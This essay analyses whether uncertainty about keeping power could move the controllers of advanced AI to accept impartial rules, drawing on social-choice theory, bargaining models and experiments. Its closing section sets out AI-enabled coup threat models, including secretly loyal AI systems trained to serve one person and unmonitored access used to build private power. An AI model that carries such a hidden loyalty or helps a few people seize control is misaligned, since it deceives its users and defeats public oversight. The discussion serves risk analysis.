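# Do those who control advanced AI know they will stay on top? Uncertainty as a motive for impartial rules

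## What it means to choose rules without knowing who will end up on top

A small number of people decide what the world's most capable AI systems may do. They also have a large say in their own limits, such as whether a court can inspect their use of the systems or whether one person can give orders alone. Economists and political philosophers have argued since the 1940s that people choose fairer rules when they do not know which position they will hold under them. By the same reasoning, if the people in charge of AI are unsure enough about their own future, they might accept rules that protect everyone else as well, out of self-interest.

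Suppose that six people control the strongest AI system: four executives of the company that built it and two officials who direct its use by the police and the army. One of them proposes a rule under which an independent court would see a log of every large task the system carries out, nobody could use the system against a person for their politics, and repeal would need the legislature's consent. For now the rule would restrict the six without benefiting them, since they give the orders and have nothing to fear from them. But in five years one of the executives may have lost a boardroom fight, and one of the officials may have served a president whose enemies have since taken office. Both would then badly want the court's protection. How the six vote today depends on how likely each thinks such a fall is, how bad it would be, and whether the rule would still be in force when it came.

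The six are *controllers*, the people who decide how the most capable AI systems are used. At present, the controllers are mainly the chief executives, directors and large shareholders of a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the heads of state and senior officials who can regulate those companies or commandeer their work. The group could change considerably if, for example, a security agency took over a company's research or a firm in another country overtook that company. Everyone else is an *outsider*.

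The stakes depend on how capable AI becomes. *Transformative AI* is AI able to change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It might give someone a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Losers in ordinary business and politics usually get another try, but a decisive strategic advantage would end that. Researchers at RAND have modelled an economic counterpart, in which falling behind becomes "essentially permanent" because early leads compound. Competitors converge under some conditions in the same model, so a permanent winner is possible but not certain.

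### The imagined veil

Two economists, William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953, independently hit on a way to judge a society without favouring oneself. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, reconstructs the argument. An impartial judge is someone who does not know which place in the society they will occupy. Harsanyi treated that ignorance as an equal chance of landing in every place, from the best to the worst. The judge then chooses as a rational person chooses among gambles, by *expected utility*: multiply the welfare that each outcome brings by its probability, and add up the results. With n people whose welfare levels are u₁ to uₙ, the sum comes to

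(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is simply the average welfare of the society. The impartial judge therefore prefers the society with the highest average. In 1955 Harsanyi added that the judge must value each place by the tastes of the person who holds it. Mongin thinks that the jump from ignorance to equal chances is especially easy to attack, since knowing nothing about one's odds is not the same as knowing that they are equal.

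The philosopher John Rawls assumed that people know less about themselves, and he reached a different conclusion. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a *veil of ignorance*. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, values, attitude to risk or generation. They therefore cannot tailor the principles to their own advantage. Rawls held that they would insist on equal basic rights, and would allow inequalities of wealth and authority only where these benefit everyone, particularly the least advantaged.

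His main argument relies on a rule called *maximin*, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. For example, each of ten people might have a welfare of 50 under one set of rules, while under another, nine have 70 and one has 10. Harsanyi's judge chooses the second set because average welfare is 64 rather than 50. A person who follows maximin chooses the first because the lowest welfare is 50 rather than 10.

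Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought it absurd to choose by maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin forbids taking the Chicago job, however small the chance of a crash and however good the job. Followed consistently, the rule would also forbid crossing a street.

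Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists three conditions under which he thought it reasonable: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the chooser can live with the guaranteed minimum and cares little for gains above it, and the other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. He later gave the point about probabilities only a minor role. He also stressed that the choice of basic principles is final, so a loss can't be recouped.

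Harsanyi clearly has the stronger argument for everyday choices, but AI controllers face a less ordinary one. If someone may soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, the rules could be very hard to renegotiate, and a controller who falls behind without protection could lose everything. That is close to the situation Rawls had in mind. Unlike his imaginary parties, however, controllers know how much risk they are willing to take, and people who have fought their way to the top of a company or a state may be willing to take a lot.

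Both arguments have a more basic limit, which is that a controller knows who they are and can decline the thought experiment. Ronald Dworkin and other critics of Rawls objected that an agreement nobody actually made cannot bind anyone. Rawls defends the veil as a way for people to work out what they already believe about justice. That may persuade a controller who wants to be just, but it gives one who doesn't no motive to choose impartial rules.

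### The real one

The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, start from a self-interested person who must choose how a group will make its decisions for years to come. This person knows who they are but cannot predict whether they will be on the winning or losing side of any particular decision, so they expect to be on each side some of the time.

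Someone choosing how many people must agree before a group acts has to weigh the harm that other people's decisions will do them against the time and haggling that agreement takes. The harm falls as more people must agree and reaches zero when everyone has a veto, while the time and haggling climb steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. The chooser picks the number at which the two together are lowest. Among the six controllers, a rule that lets any one of them direct the AI system leaves each with five others to fear, while a rule that requires all six lets a single holdout block everything. Someone who does not know whether they will give the orders or be subject to them will probably choose a number in between. But Buchanan and Tullock also point out that a person who can reasonably expect to be dictator foresees no harm from others, which leaves that person no reason to require anyone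 else's agreement.

In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) argue that the more general a rule is and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for people to foresee how it will treat them. A dairy farmer will fight a cut in milk price supports because the loss is obvious. The same farmer might support a rule that ends political interference with all prices, because its effect on the farm is much harder to work out once every other price has moved too. The longer a rule lasts, the less people can say about their own circumstances under it. Brennan and Buchanan call the result a veil of uncertainty and argue that it pushes people to avoid disaster first. They give the example of a rule that picks one citizen at random to decide who goes to prison and for how long. Almost everyone would reject this rule, even though everyone has the same chance of holding the power.

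Accident liability is perhaps the easiest case. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2010, calls it Buchanan's standard example. People know a great deal about themselves, but they do not know whether they will be the injurer or the victim in their next road accident. A driver who pushes for lax compensation rules may later be the one who needs compensation. Since nearly everyone faces this uncertainty, they can agree on a reasonable rule without appealing to fairness. Caplan adds that a king, on this approach, need not pretend to be anything else, so the rule has to be one from which even he can expect to benefit.

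The example also shows that such a veil hides less from some parties than from others. A haulage firm with a thousand lorries can predict fairly well that it will pay compensation more often than it collects it, so it will lobby for rules that favour those who pay. AI controllers may resemble the ordinary driver or the haulage firm, and their motive for choosing impartial rules depends largely on which they resemble.

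The difference between the two traditions is captured by a distinction that the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule draws in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001), between people who do not know who they are and people who know who they are but not who will gain. Real constitutions mostly rely on the second kind of ignorance, and their drafters can create some of it on purpose. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution, a change in the pay of Congress takes effect only after the next election, so legislators who vote for a rise cannot be sure of collecting it. Controllers of advanced AI could similarly agree today on a rule that starts in ten years. Vermeule also notes that James Madison dismissed attempts to remove self-interest at its source and preferred to set officials with rival interests against one another. The separation of powers remains the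 main American safeguard, and veil of ignorance rules supplement it.

A *natural veil* is real uncertainty about one's own future position that gives a self-interested person a reason to choose *impartial rules*, meaning rules that treat people alike whoever turns out to hold power. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that everyone must consent to a constitution, which gives each person a veto and so prevents a single faction from writing one to suit itself. Outsiders have no such veto over the controllers of AI. Without it, the main thing that keeps a faction from writing self-serving rules is that it can't foresee how they will work out. Buchanan and Tullock thought that even a constitutional dictator might choose generally good rules for this reason. They were much less hopeful about a dominant group that knows it is dominant. On economic motives alone, they wrote, its members "would never rationally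 choose" to give the less fortunate an equal part in government. Movement between groups would soften this conclusion, because today's members could then expect to spend some time outside the dominant group.

### When a natural veil works

An example with invented numbers shows when a natural veil can affect a controller's choice. Suppose we score a controller's welfare from 0 to 100, with and without the proposed court. A controller who stays in control scores 100 without the court and 90 with it. One who loses control scores 0 without the court and 60 with it, because the court protects them from prison and lets them keep their property. The court therefore lowers the score by 10 for a controller who stays in control and raises it by 60 for one who loses control.

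First, the controller must be unsure of their future position. With a 5% chance of falling, their expected welfare is 95 without the rule and 88.5 with it, so they vote no. With a 30% chance, it is 70 without the rule and 81 with it, so they vote yes. The break-even point is a one-in-seven chance, or about 14%. A controller who was certain to fall would not choose impartially either, because they would want rules that favour the fallen.

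The controller must also dislike the risk. If the rule moves ten points of power from whoever is on top to whoever has fallen, it can cost 10 in welfare and save 60, because the first ten points may be the difference between safety and ruin, while the last ten add little to an already overwhelming position. A controller who valued every point of power equally would weigh a cost of 10 against a saving of 10, and would accept the rule only if their chance of falling were above one half.

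The rule also has to last after the uncertainty ends. A court protects nobody if the winners abolish it as soon as they know they have won. If the court has an even chance of surviving until the controller needs it, the expected saving drops from 60 to 30, and the break-even chance of losing power rises from 14% to 25%.

Lastly, the rule must protect a position that the controller could fall into. An executive who expects, at worst, to retire rich and well connected gains little from a rule that protects ordinary citizens from surveillance. An executive who expects a fall to mean assassination may gain little from a court. If the court would help in only half of the controller's possible falls, and it still has an even chance of surviving, the break-even point rises again, to 40%.

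All four conditions fit into one line. Let p be the chance of falling, q the chance that the rule is still in force when that happens, s the chance that the fall ends in a position the rule covers, L the welfare that the rule then saves, and c its cost to a controller who stays on top. Accepting the rule pays if

p × q × s × L > (1 − p) × c

The size of L relative to c reflects dislike of risk. Because the terms on the left are multiplied together, one very small term is enough to defeat the rule, and several middling ones can also defeat it. A case for the natural veil therefore needs more than evidence that controllers are uncertain.

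### Sources of uncertainty and the five positions

The uncertainty could have five sources. The controlling group may split, and some members may *purge* (remove) others. Every controller will eventually die, retire or leave office, without being sure who will succeed them or how that successor will treat the people and projects they leave behind. A government may *nationalize* an AI company, taking ownership or control from the people who run it. A rival company or state may pull ahead. And the AI systems may act against their controllers' wishes in ways the controllers cannot stop (*loss of control*).

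People who accept that controllers face some uncertainty still disagree about where it leads. Some think uncertain controllers should prefer to share power. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues this for the United States and China, as long as neither knows which of them might end up on top. Others think advanced AI removes the uncertainties that made earlier rulers compromise. A third view is that uncertainty leads to *preemptive seizure*, in which people take power first for fear that someone else will. A fourth is that controllers would strike a bargain, but it would break once the winner is known. This is a *commitment problem*, because nobody can convince others that they will keep their word when they would gain by breaking it. A fifth is that the rules would hold but protect only insiders, since constitutions tend to entrench their authors' existing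 advantages.

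## The case that uncertain controllers should prefer to share power

Controllers who are unsure of staying on top may do better by sharing power than by gambling on getting all of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, when neither knows who will win. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both would gain from this exchange, because a guarantee of 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything. They argue that the two countries must agree before the race ends, since the winner will have no reason to share afterwards.

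They make a similar point about power within one country. Virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no person or tiny group should be able to seize complete control of the government, so society could act almost unanimously to prevent this. As it becomes clearer who might gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep and expand it, and restrictions will come too late.

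In the domestic version, an ordinary citizen has practically no chance of ruling alone, and so gives up very little by agreeing that nobody should. But the agreement of the few who do have a chance matters most, and their choice looks more like the one between the two countries.

A 20% chance of holding all the power and a guaranteed 20% of it give the same share on average, so the choice between them depends only on how someone feels about risk. Anyone who dislikes risk at all will take the guaranteed share. For the same reason, a rival with an 80% chance should prefer a guaranteed 80%. If both sides dislike risk and agree on the odds, dividing power in proportion to those odds suits them both.

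### How much there is to gain

Fin Moorhouse later put numbers on the argument in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), using the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a person values exactly as much as a given gamble. For example, suppose that someone has an even chance of ending up with 100 units of wealth or 25, and that they value wealth at its square root. The two outcomes have values of 10 and 5, or 7.5 on average. A guaranteed 56.25 units also has a value of 7.5, so that is the certainty equivalent. Suppose a second person faces the same gamble with the opposite luck, getting 25 whenever the first gets 100. If they pool their wealth and split it equally, each is certain of 62.5. That is 6.25 units more than the gamble's certainty equivalent, so both are better off even though pooling creates no new wealth.

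In the main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Value is the base-10 logarithm of resources, so 1 unit has a value of 0, 10 units a value of 1, and 10,000 units a value of 4. A country whose chance of winning is p therefore has an expected value of 4p. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it would value equally, is 10 to the power 4p units.

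At even odds, that comes to 100 units. Each country would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 instead of the gamble, so the two need only 200 units between them to be as well off as they would be without a deal. The other 9,800 are the *surplus*, which they can divide however they like. For any odds,

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
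|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split gives each side 5,000 units, with a value of about 3.7. The favourite accepts this if 4p is no more than 3.7, which means its chance of winning, p, is at most 92.5%. An even split therefore suits both countries when each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning. Outside that range, some deal still suits both, but the terms become very lopsided. A favourite with a 99% chance would insist on at least 91% of the units.

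On these assumptions, even a controller who is 90% sure of winning would prefer half of everything to the gamble. The case for sharing is even stronger with more contenders. If six controllers had equal chances of taking sole command, each would value the gamble at fewer than 5 units, compared with the 1,667 each would get from an equal division.

However, six people who divide everything among themselves have not adopted impartial rules. Forethought argues that outsiders would also benefit from a deal between great powers, because a single autocrat could impose one set of values on everybody, with nowhere to escape, while even two rival systems would allow comparison, competition and trade. OscarD, who commented on the forum post announcing the paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, worries more that two camps would threaten and fight each other. He would prefer a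 jointly built AI that gives weight to both countries' values. Either way, outsiders benefit only as a side effect, because the contenders have to make concessions only to rivals who could win.

### Why the gains shrink with waiting

Moorhouse also argues that both sides should want to make a deal as early as possible. The argument starts from the fact that news may move a consistent forecast in either direction, but the average of the possible new estimates must equal today's estimate. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. For example, if the American government expected its chance of winning to rise from 80% to 85% by next year, it should already put its chance at 85%.

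The surplus falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance towards even. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance today, which gives a surplus of 8,409 units, and next year its chance is equally likely to be 70% or 90%. The surplus will then be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. Both sides should therefore expect a smaller surplus on average, even though there is a good chance that it will grow.

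The favourite might still want to wait. Suppose the two sides always divide the surplus equally. The favourite then gets 5,789 units from a deal today and either 5,308 or 6,989 from a deal next year, which is more on average. Forethought answers that the weaker side can offer the favourite better terms for signing early. In this example, any deal today that gives the favourite between about 6,091 and 6,241 units is better for both sides than waiting.

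That range is only 150 units wide, or 1.5% of everything at stake. If both sides were sure they could still make a deal next year, neither would lose much by waiting. The main danger of delay is that one side might win in the meantime, and then there may be no deal at all. How urgently controllers should act therefore depends on how suddenly they think the race could end.

### What happens if controllers like risk

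These results depend largely on the assumption that value is logarithmic in resources. If value instead rises in direct proportion to resources, so that the ten-thousandth unit is worth as much as the first, the surplus disappears. At even odds each side values the gamble at 5,000.5 units, so matching that value for both would take 10,001 units, and there are only 10,000 to divide.

Forethought notes that people with impartial moral aims may value resources more nearly in proportion to their amount. Someone who wants a comfortable life soon runs out of things to buy, but someone who wants to relieve as much suffering as possible, or to spread an ideology, can always use more. Controllers with such aims could therefore be more willing to gamble than selfish ones.

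A deal remains possible if only one side dislikes risk. At even odds, a country that values every unit of resources equally would want at least 5,000.5 units, while one that values resources logarithmically would want at least 100. That leaves a surplus of about 4,900 units to divide. But the cautious country could end up with very little of it, because it would accept 101 units rather than gamble. A controller can therefore demand better terms if they are more willing to take risks, or can pretend to be.

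In a related example from Moorhouse, the uncertainty is about how much there will be to share. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy takes off and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds. Annie is risk-neutral, while Bob values units logarithmically. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the economy takes off, and Annie promises Bob 8 if it doesn't. Annie's certainty equivalent rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's from about 32 to about 35. Both gain, but in the rich world Annie now has 130 units to Bob's 70. They started out equal, so this kind of insurance can concentrate power as well as spread it, and it gives more power to the people most willing to gamble.

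Even if both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, they can still gain from a deal if competition is wasteful. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a smaller share of a much larger total may be worth more than a contender could expect from winning, if the world needs cooperation to reach great abundance safely. Suppose the race would destroy a fifth of the 10,000 units. The two sides' certainty equivalents would then add up to only about 8,000, so a deal would again create a surplus of about 2,000, even if neither side minded risk.

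Economists measure dislike of risk with an index of relative risk aversion. The index is 0 for a person who values resources in proportion to their amount, 0.5 if value rises with the square root of resources, and 1 if it rises with the logarithm. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the index is usually above 1 and that American federal guidelines for weighing costs and benefits assume 1.4. With an index of 1.4, a favourite would accept an even split unless their chance of winning exceeded 99%. But these figures are meant for ordinary people and their incomes, and are a poor guide to people who have spent their careers taking large risks to gain power. The square root may be a safer assumption for them, and it roughly halves the surplus at even odds, from 9,800 units to about 4,900.

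The result also depends on how bad it is to lose. A drop from 10 units to 1 while the rival takes everything else is close to total defeat, but an executive who loses control of an AI company may well keep a fortune. If the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner had 9,000, each side would value the gamble at 3,000 units at even odds. The surplus would fall to 4,000 units, even with logarithmic value. A favourite would refuse an even split if its chance of winning were above about 73%.

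### What happens if both sides expect to win

Forethought's model assumes that both countries agree on the odds. Real rivals often disagree, and people competing to control the most powerful technology in the world probably rate their own chances highly. Suppose each side puts its own chance at 80%. With logarithmic value, each would accept 1,585 units, so an even split of 5,000 each is still very attractive. With square-root value, each would demand 6,432 units, and no division can satisfy both because their demands total 12,864 units and only 10,000 are available.

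If the two sides are equally overconfident, the minimum share each will accept is the same, so if an even split fails, every other split fails too. An even split fails when each side puts its own chance of winning above 92.5% with logarithmic value, or above about 70% with square-root value. With proportional value, any overconfidence prevents a deal. Confidence of 70% on both sides is not extraordinary, so overconfidence is a serious problem for equal sharing unless controllers are very averse to risk.

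A more modest deal is much less fragile. Instead of dividing everything equally, the two sides could agree that whoever wins will give the loser a small part of the 10,000 units and keep the rest. The figures below are the highest chance of winning at which a contender would still accept:

| What the loser receives | Value rises with the logarithm | Value rises with the square root |
|---|---|---|
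| Half | 92.5% | 70% |
| A tenth | 98.5% | 86% |
| A hundredth | 99.8% | 95% |

Small guarantees also capture much of the benefit. With logarithmic value and even odds, the gamble is worth 100 units without a deal. If the winner promises the loser a hundredth of everything, it is worth 1,000, and if the winner promises a tenth, about 3,000. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding ruin, which only requires the winner to give up a small share.

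This suggests that the argument from uncertainty supports a guaranteed minimum for the losers much more strongly than it supports equal power. A confident controller might reasonably refuse to give up half of everything, yet accept a rule that lets defeated rivals keep their freedom, their property and a small share of the new wealth. Such a minimum is also more likely to be impartial, because the controllers could extend it to everyone while giving up little, whereas they could hardly promise half of the world's power to each of several billion people.

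### How people choose behind a veil in the laboratory

These calculations describe people who weigh risks consistently. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) tested how people actually choose when they don't know their position, and whether fear for themselves or concern for others motivates their choices. The working-paper version, Hörisch (2008), describes an experiment with 167 students at the University of Mannheim. Each participant divided 12 units of money between two positions, and every unit moved from the first to the second lost half its value. Equalizing the payoffs meant moving 8 units, which left 4 in each position and reduced the total from 12 to 8.

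Students who knew they held the first position, with another student in the second, gave away 1.61 units on average. Students who chose before learning which position they would hold, with even odds, moved 3.48 units. In a third version the odds were the same but there was no other student, and nobody received the money assigned to the empty position. Students still moved 3.07 units, even though concern for others could play no part.

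More than three-quarters of the increase behind the veil therefore appeared when people had only themselves to protect. Men moved almost the same amount whether or not another person was involved (2.81 and 2.72 units), while women moved clearly more when another person was involved (5.00 and 3.69). This supports the case for the natural veil, because it means uncertainty can produce more equal choices even among people who care little about fairness.

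Behind the veil, however, only 14% of the students chose full equality, and 28% moved nothing, even though they had an even chance of ending up with nothing. Hörisch also describes an earlier experiment by Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, in which groups chose among ways of distributing income and were paid accordingly. No group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. The most popular principle was to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a guaranteed minimum, which is close to the modest floor that remains in the model despite overconfidence.

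In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in fields of very different quality, with help from an AI assistant. The participant chose a principle for the assistant to follow, either helping the players with the worst fields or collecting as many trees as possible by helping those with the best. Only some participants knew which field they had. In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were about nine times as high among those who did not know. In the next three, they were between two and five times as high.

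The effect disappeared in the fifth study, where participants saw charts of the results but only the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" in place of descriptions of the principles. Uncertainty may do less to make people favor impartial rules if they see only the outcomes, without a description of what makes one rule fairer than another. Controllers comparing technical plans for using AI could easily be in that situation.

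Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would keep their principle once they knew their position. They gave participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some had benefited from choosing to help the worst-off, but now had a good field and would gain by switching. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. A choice made under uncertainty can therefore outlast the uncertainty to some extent. But the extra round was hypothetical, the largest harvest bonus in the original task was £1.50, and a third of the people who had chosen behind the veil still switched. A controller who has just won a decisive strategic advantage would have far more to gain by switching.

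The two experiments suggest different motives. In the first tree-harvesting study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call that choice fair. In the fourth study, participants who knew that the other players were computer programs still favoured the worst-off more often behind the veil, even though there were no other people to treat fairly. Schildberg-Hörisch's comparison seems the better guide to self-interest because it removes the other person.

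Real controllers have some idea of their prospects, so it matters how people behave under partial uncertainty. The economist Anke Gerber and two colleagues let people join communities with different redistribution rules before learning how productive they would be, and varied how much people knew in advance. People redistributed more when they did not know their productivity, but the amount depended less on the degree of uncertainty than theory predicted. If controllers behave similarly, knowing somewhat more or less about who is likely to win would not greatly change their willingness to share.

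Evidence from real constitutions is weaker. Political scientists on the Veil of Ignorance Project coded the passages in 16 national constitutions that grant or deny someone a power. They reasoned that drafters are less certain of keeping political office than of keeping their wealth or their standing as experts, and so agree more easily on rules about political authority. They therefore took a constitution's focus on political authority, and especially on power over other people, as a sign that its drafters were uncertain. By that measure, drafters in more democratic countries were more uncertain, which makes sense if they expected to lose elections. But because the researchers inferred the drafters' uncertainty from the constitutions themselves, their results fit the idea that uncertain rulers write more impartial rules without testing it.

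### Whether it is too early to decide

Uncertainty about who will win makes a fair deal possible, but controllers who make a deal while they are still uncertain are also more likely to make a foolish one. They may not understand what the resources they are dividing could do, or what they themselves would want after more thought. For this reason, many people who expect AI to transform the world think humanity should put off permanent decisions for as long as possible.

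A deal can be sensible even for someone who ends up losing by it, such as a homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire. Forethought is concerned with deals that were unwise given what people could have known when they signed. Moorhouse recalls that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became enormously rich.

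AI controllers are more like the insiders than the people who sold. They know more than almost anyone else about what the technology may soon do, and they can pay for advice. The people they represent may face the greater danger. A head of state who trades away part of a country's future resources commits citizens who had no say, and a mistake could be irreversible if people can no longer earn back lost wealth by working.

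Moorhouse proposes several safeguards. People would have to show that they understand a deal before entering it. An impartial body, perhaps advised by a later and wiser AI system, could cancel a deal that was clearly misjudged from the start. Society could also limit how much anyone may stake, for example to 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, or restrict what the owners may do with what they receive.

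The limit on stakes looks like the most useful of these safeguards. It caps the size of any mistake, and it may not sacrifice much, since in the model a promise to give the loser a tenth of everything already raises the value of the gamble from 100 units to about 3,000. The power to cancel deals is riskier because the winner will have a strong reason to claim that the deal was a mistake, so its usefulness depends on how independent the deciding body is.

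The parties could also agree for a limited time. Forethought suggests that a first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commit the parties to negotiate again afterwards. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But by the time of a review, the parties will know far more about who is stronger, and the stronger party will ask for better terms. They may also race to gain strength before the talks begin. A time limit therefore reduces the harm from an early mistake, but it also removes some of the protection that made an early deal worthwhile.

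Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on the forum post, suggests that if the parties can trust wiser people in the future to cancel a bad deal, they could perhaps trust them to set all the terms. Today's controllers would agree only on general principles of exchange and leave their successors to apply them fairly. He also suspects that wise deals would look quite different from any Moorhouse describes.

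Like Brennan and Buchanan's general rules, such principles are easier to accept because their effects are hard to predict. The parties also need to know less about the future to agree on them. But an agreement to share "fairly" would do little to protect a defeated controller if the winner or the winner's appointee decided what was fair. The parties could partly solve this by agreeing in advance on a minimum, such as a tenth of all resources and freedom from persecution, and leaving only what lies above it to later interpretation.

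## The case that advanced AI removes the uncertainties that made rulers compromise

A controller has a selfish reason to share power only while somebody else might take it from them. Rulers have always been in that position because they have needed soldiers, officials, lenders and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. If AI could do the work of all these people, a ruler would have much less reason to make concessions to them.

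### Why rulers needed other people

The Stuart kings of England spent more than they earned and covered part of the difference by forcing wealthy subjects to lend to them. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. North and Weingast (1989) describe in *Constitutions and Commitment* how he paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. Such treatment helps explain why London's financiers later sided with Parliament against the Crown.

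Opponents dethroned two Stuart kings. Charles I, unlike the kings of France and Spain, had no standing army to crush the uprising that led to civil war in the 1640s. James II nearly shut out the opposing Whig party by rewriting the charters of towns that elected members of Parliament. Only one of the 104 members returned by the rechartered towns was a Whig. But James then turned on his own supporters, who joined the Whigs in removing him in 1688.

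Under the settlement that followed, only Parliament could raise new taxes. Parliament could also audit the Crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. In return, Parliament gave the new king, William III, enough revenue to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast call the arrangement self-enforcing because it gave the king money he badly wanted, and a king who broke it risked losing his throne. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which suggests that lenders now expected repayment. Economic historians have since questioned how much the settlement changed, because interest rates did not fall at once and property had long been fairly secure. Even so, the king accepted limits because he needed other people's money and could not stop them from removing him.

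The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed selectorate theory, a more general account of such dependence. Bueno de Mesquita (2000) explains in *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* that every leader relies on a *ruling coalition* (he calls it the winning coalition), the group whose joint support keeps the leader in office. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some chance of joining that group. A leader can buy support with private rewards, which only the coalition receives, or with public goods such as fair courts and national defence, which benefit everyone.

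Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of money, and spending it all on public goods would be worth 5 units to each citizen. If the leader needs only ten supporters, dividing the money among them gives each 100 units, so they will prefer private rewards. If the leader needs 500, each would get only 2 units, so they will prefer the public goods. Supporters in a small coalition also risk more by defecting. If a challenger needed ten people from a selectorate of 1,000 and chose them at random, a defector would have a 1% chance of a place, compared with 50% if the challenger needed 500.

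Taken to its limit, the theory implies that a leader who needed no supporters because of AI could keep all 1,000 units. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they hold power, while private rewards make up a growing share of what they provide, though coalition size had a larger effect than time in office. The pattern fits the idea that security makes rulers less willing to compromise, although other things also change during a long reign.

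*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole states. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which encouraged them to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services.

Needing soldiers also makes a ruler's future hard to predict. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a crisis they tend to back whoever they expect the other soldiers to back. A plotter with a tenth of the army may therefore win by capturing the radio station and announcing that the generals have agreed to the coup, even if most of the other soldiers prefer the government. The plotter then needs the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government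 in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

### How AI could end each dependence

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could make it easier for a few people to seize control of a country. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

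The first danger is a workforce of AI systems that obey one leader. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, and a ruler could replace them with systems that would not. Davidson and his co-authors expect public pressure for AI that follows the law, but describe how it could fail. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The head of state is the lawful commander, so the demand for obedience would sound reasonable. The robots' obedience would not depend on which side the other soldiers were likely to join. AI could also replace workers who went on strike against a coup, and later even the people who helped carry it out.

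AI systems might also have a *secret loyalty*, meaning that someone has trained them to advance one person's interests without telling their users. A chief executive could order a company's AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Eventually an army might install the descendants of these systems without knowing about the loyalty. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that it might be enough for a tenth of the systems to have this loyalty, if the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

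Finally, a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves. Executives could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it makes them more productive, and officials could demand it for national security. They could then use it to outwit political opponents, hack an army's robots or design new weapons. Automated factories could also let them build a private army in secret, without the many workers this has always taken, any of whom might report it.

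AI could also weaken taxpayers. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. The English Parliament could bargain with the king because it controlled his income. A legislature would lose much of that leverage if most of the government's money came from a few companies that the head of state could pressure directly.

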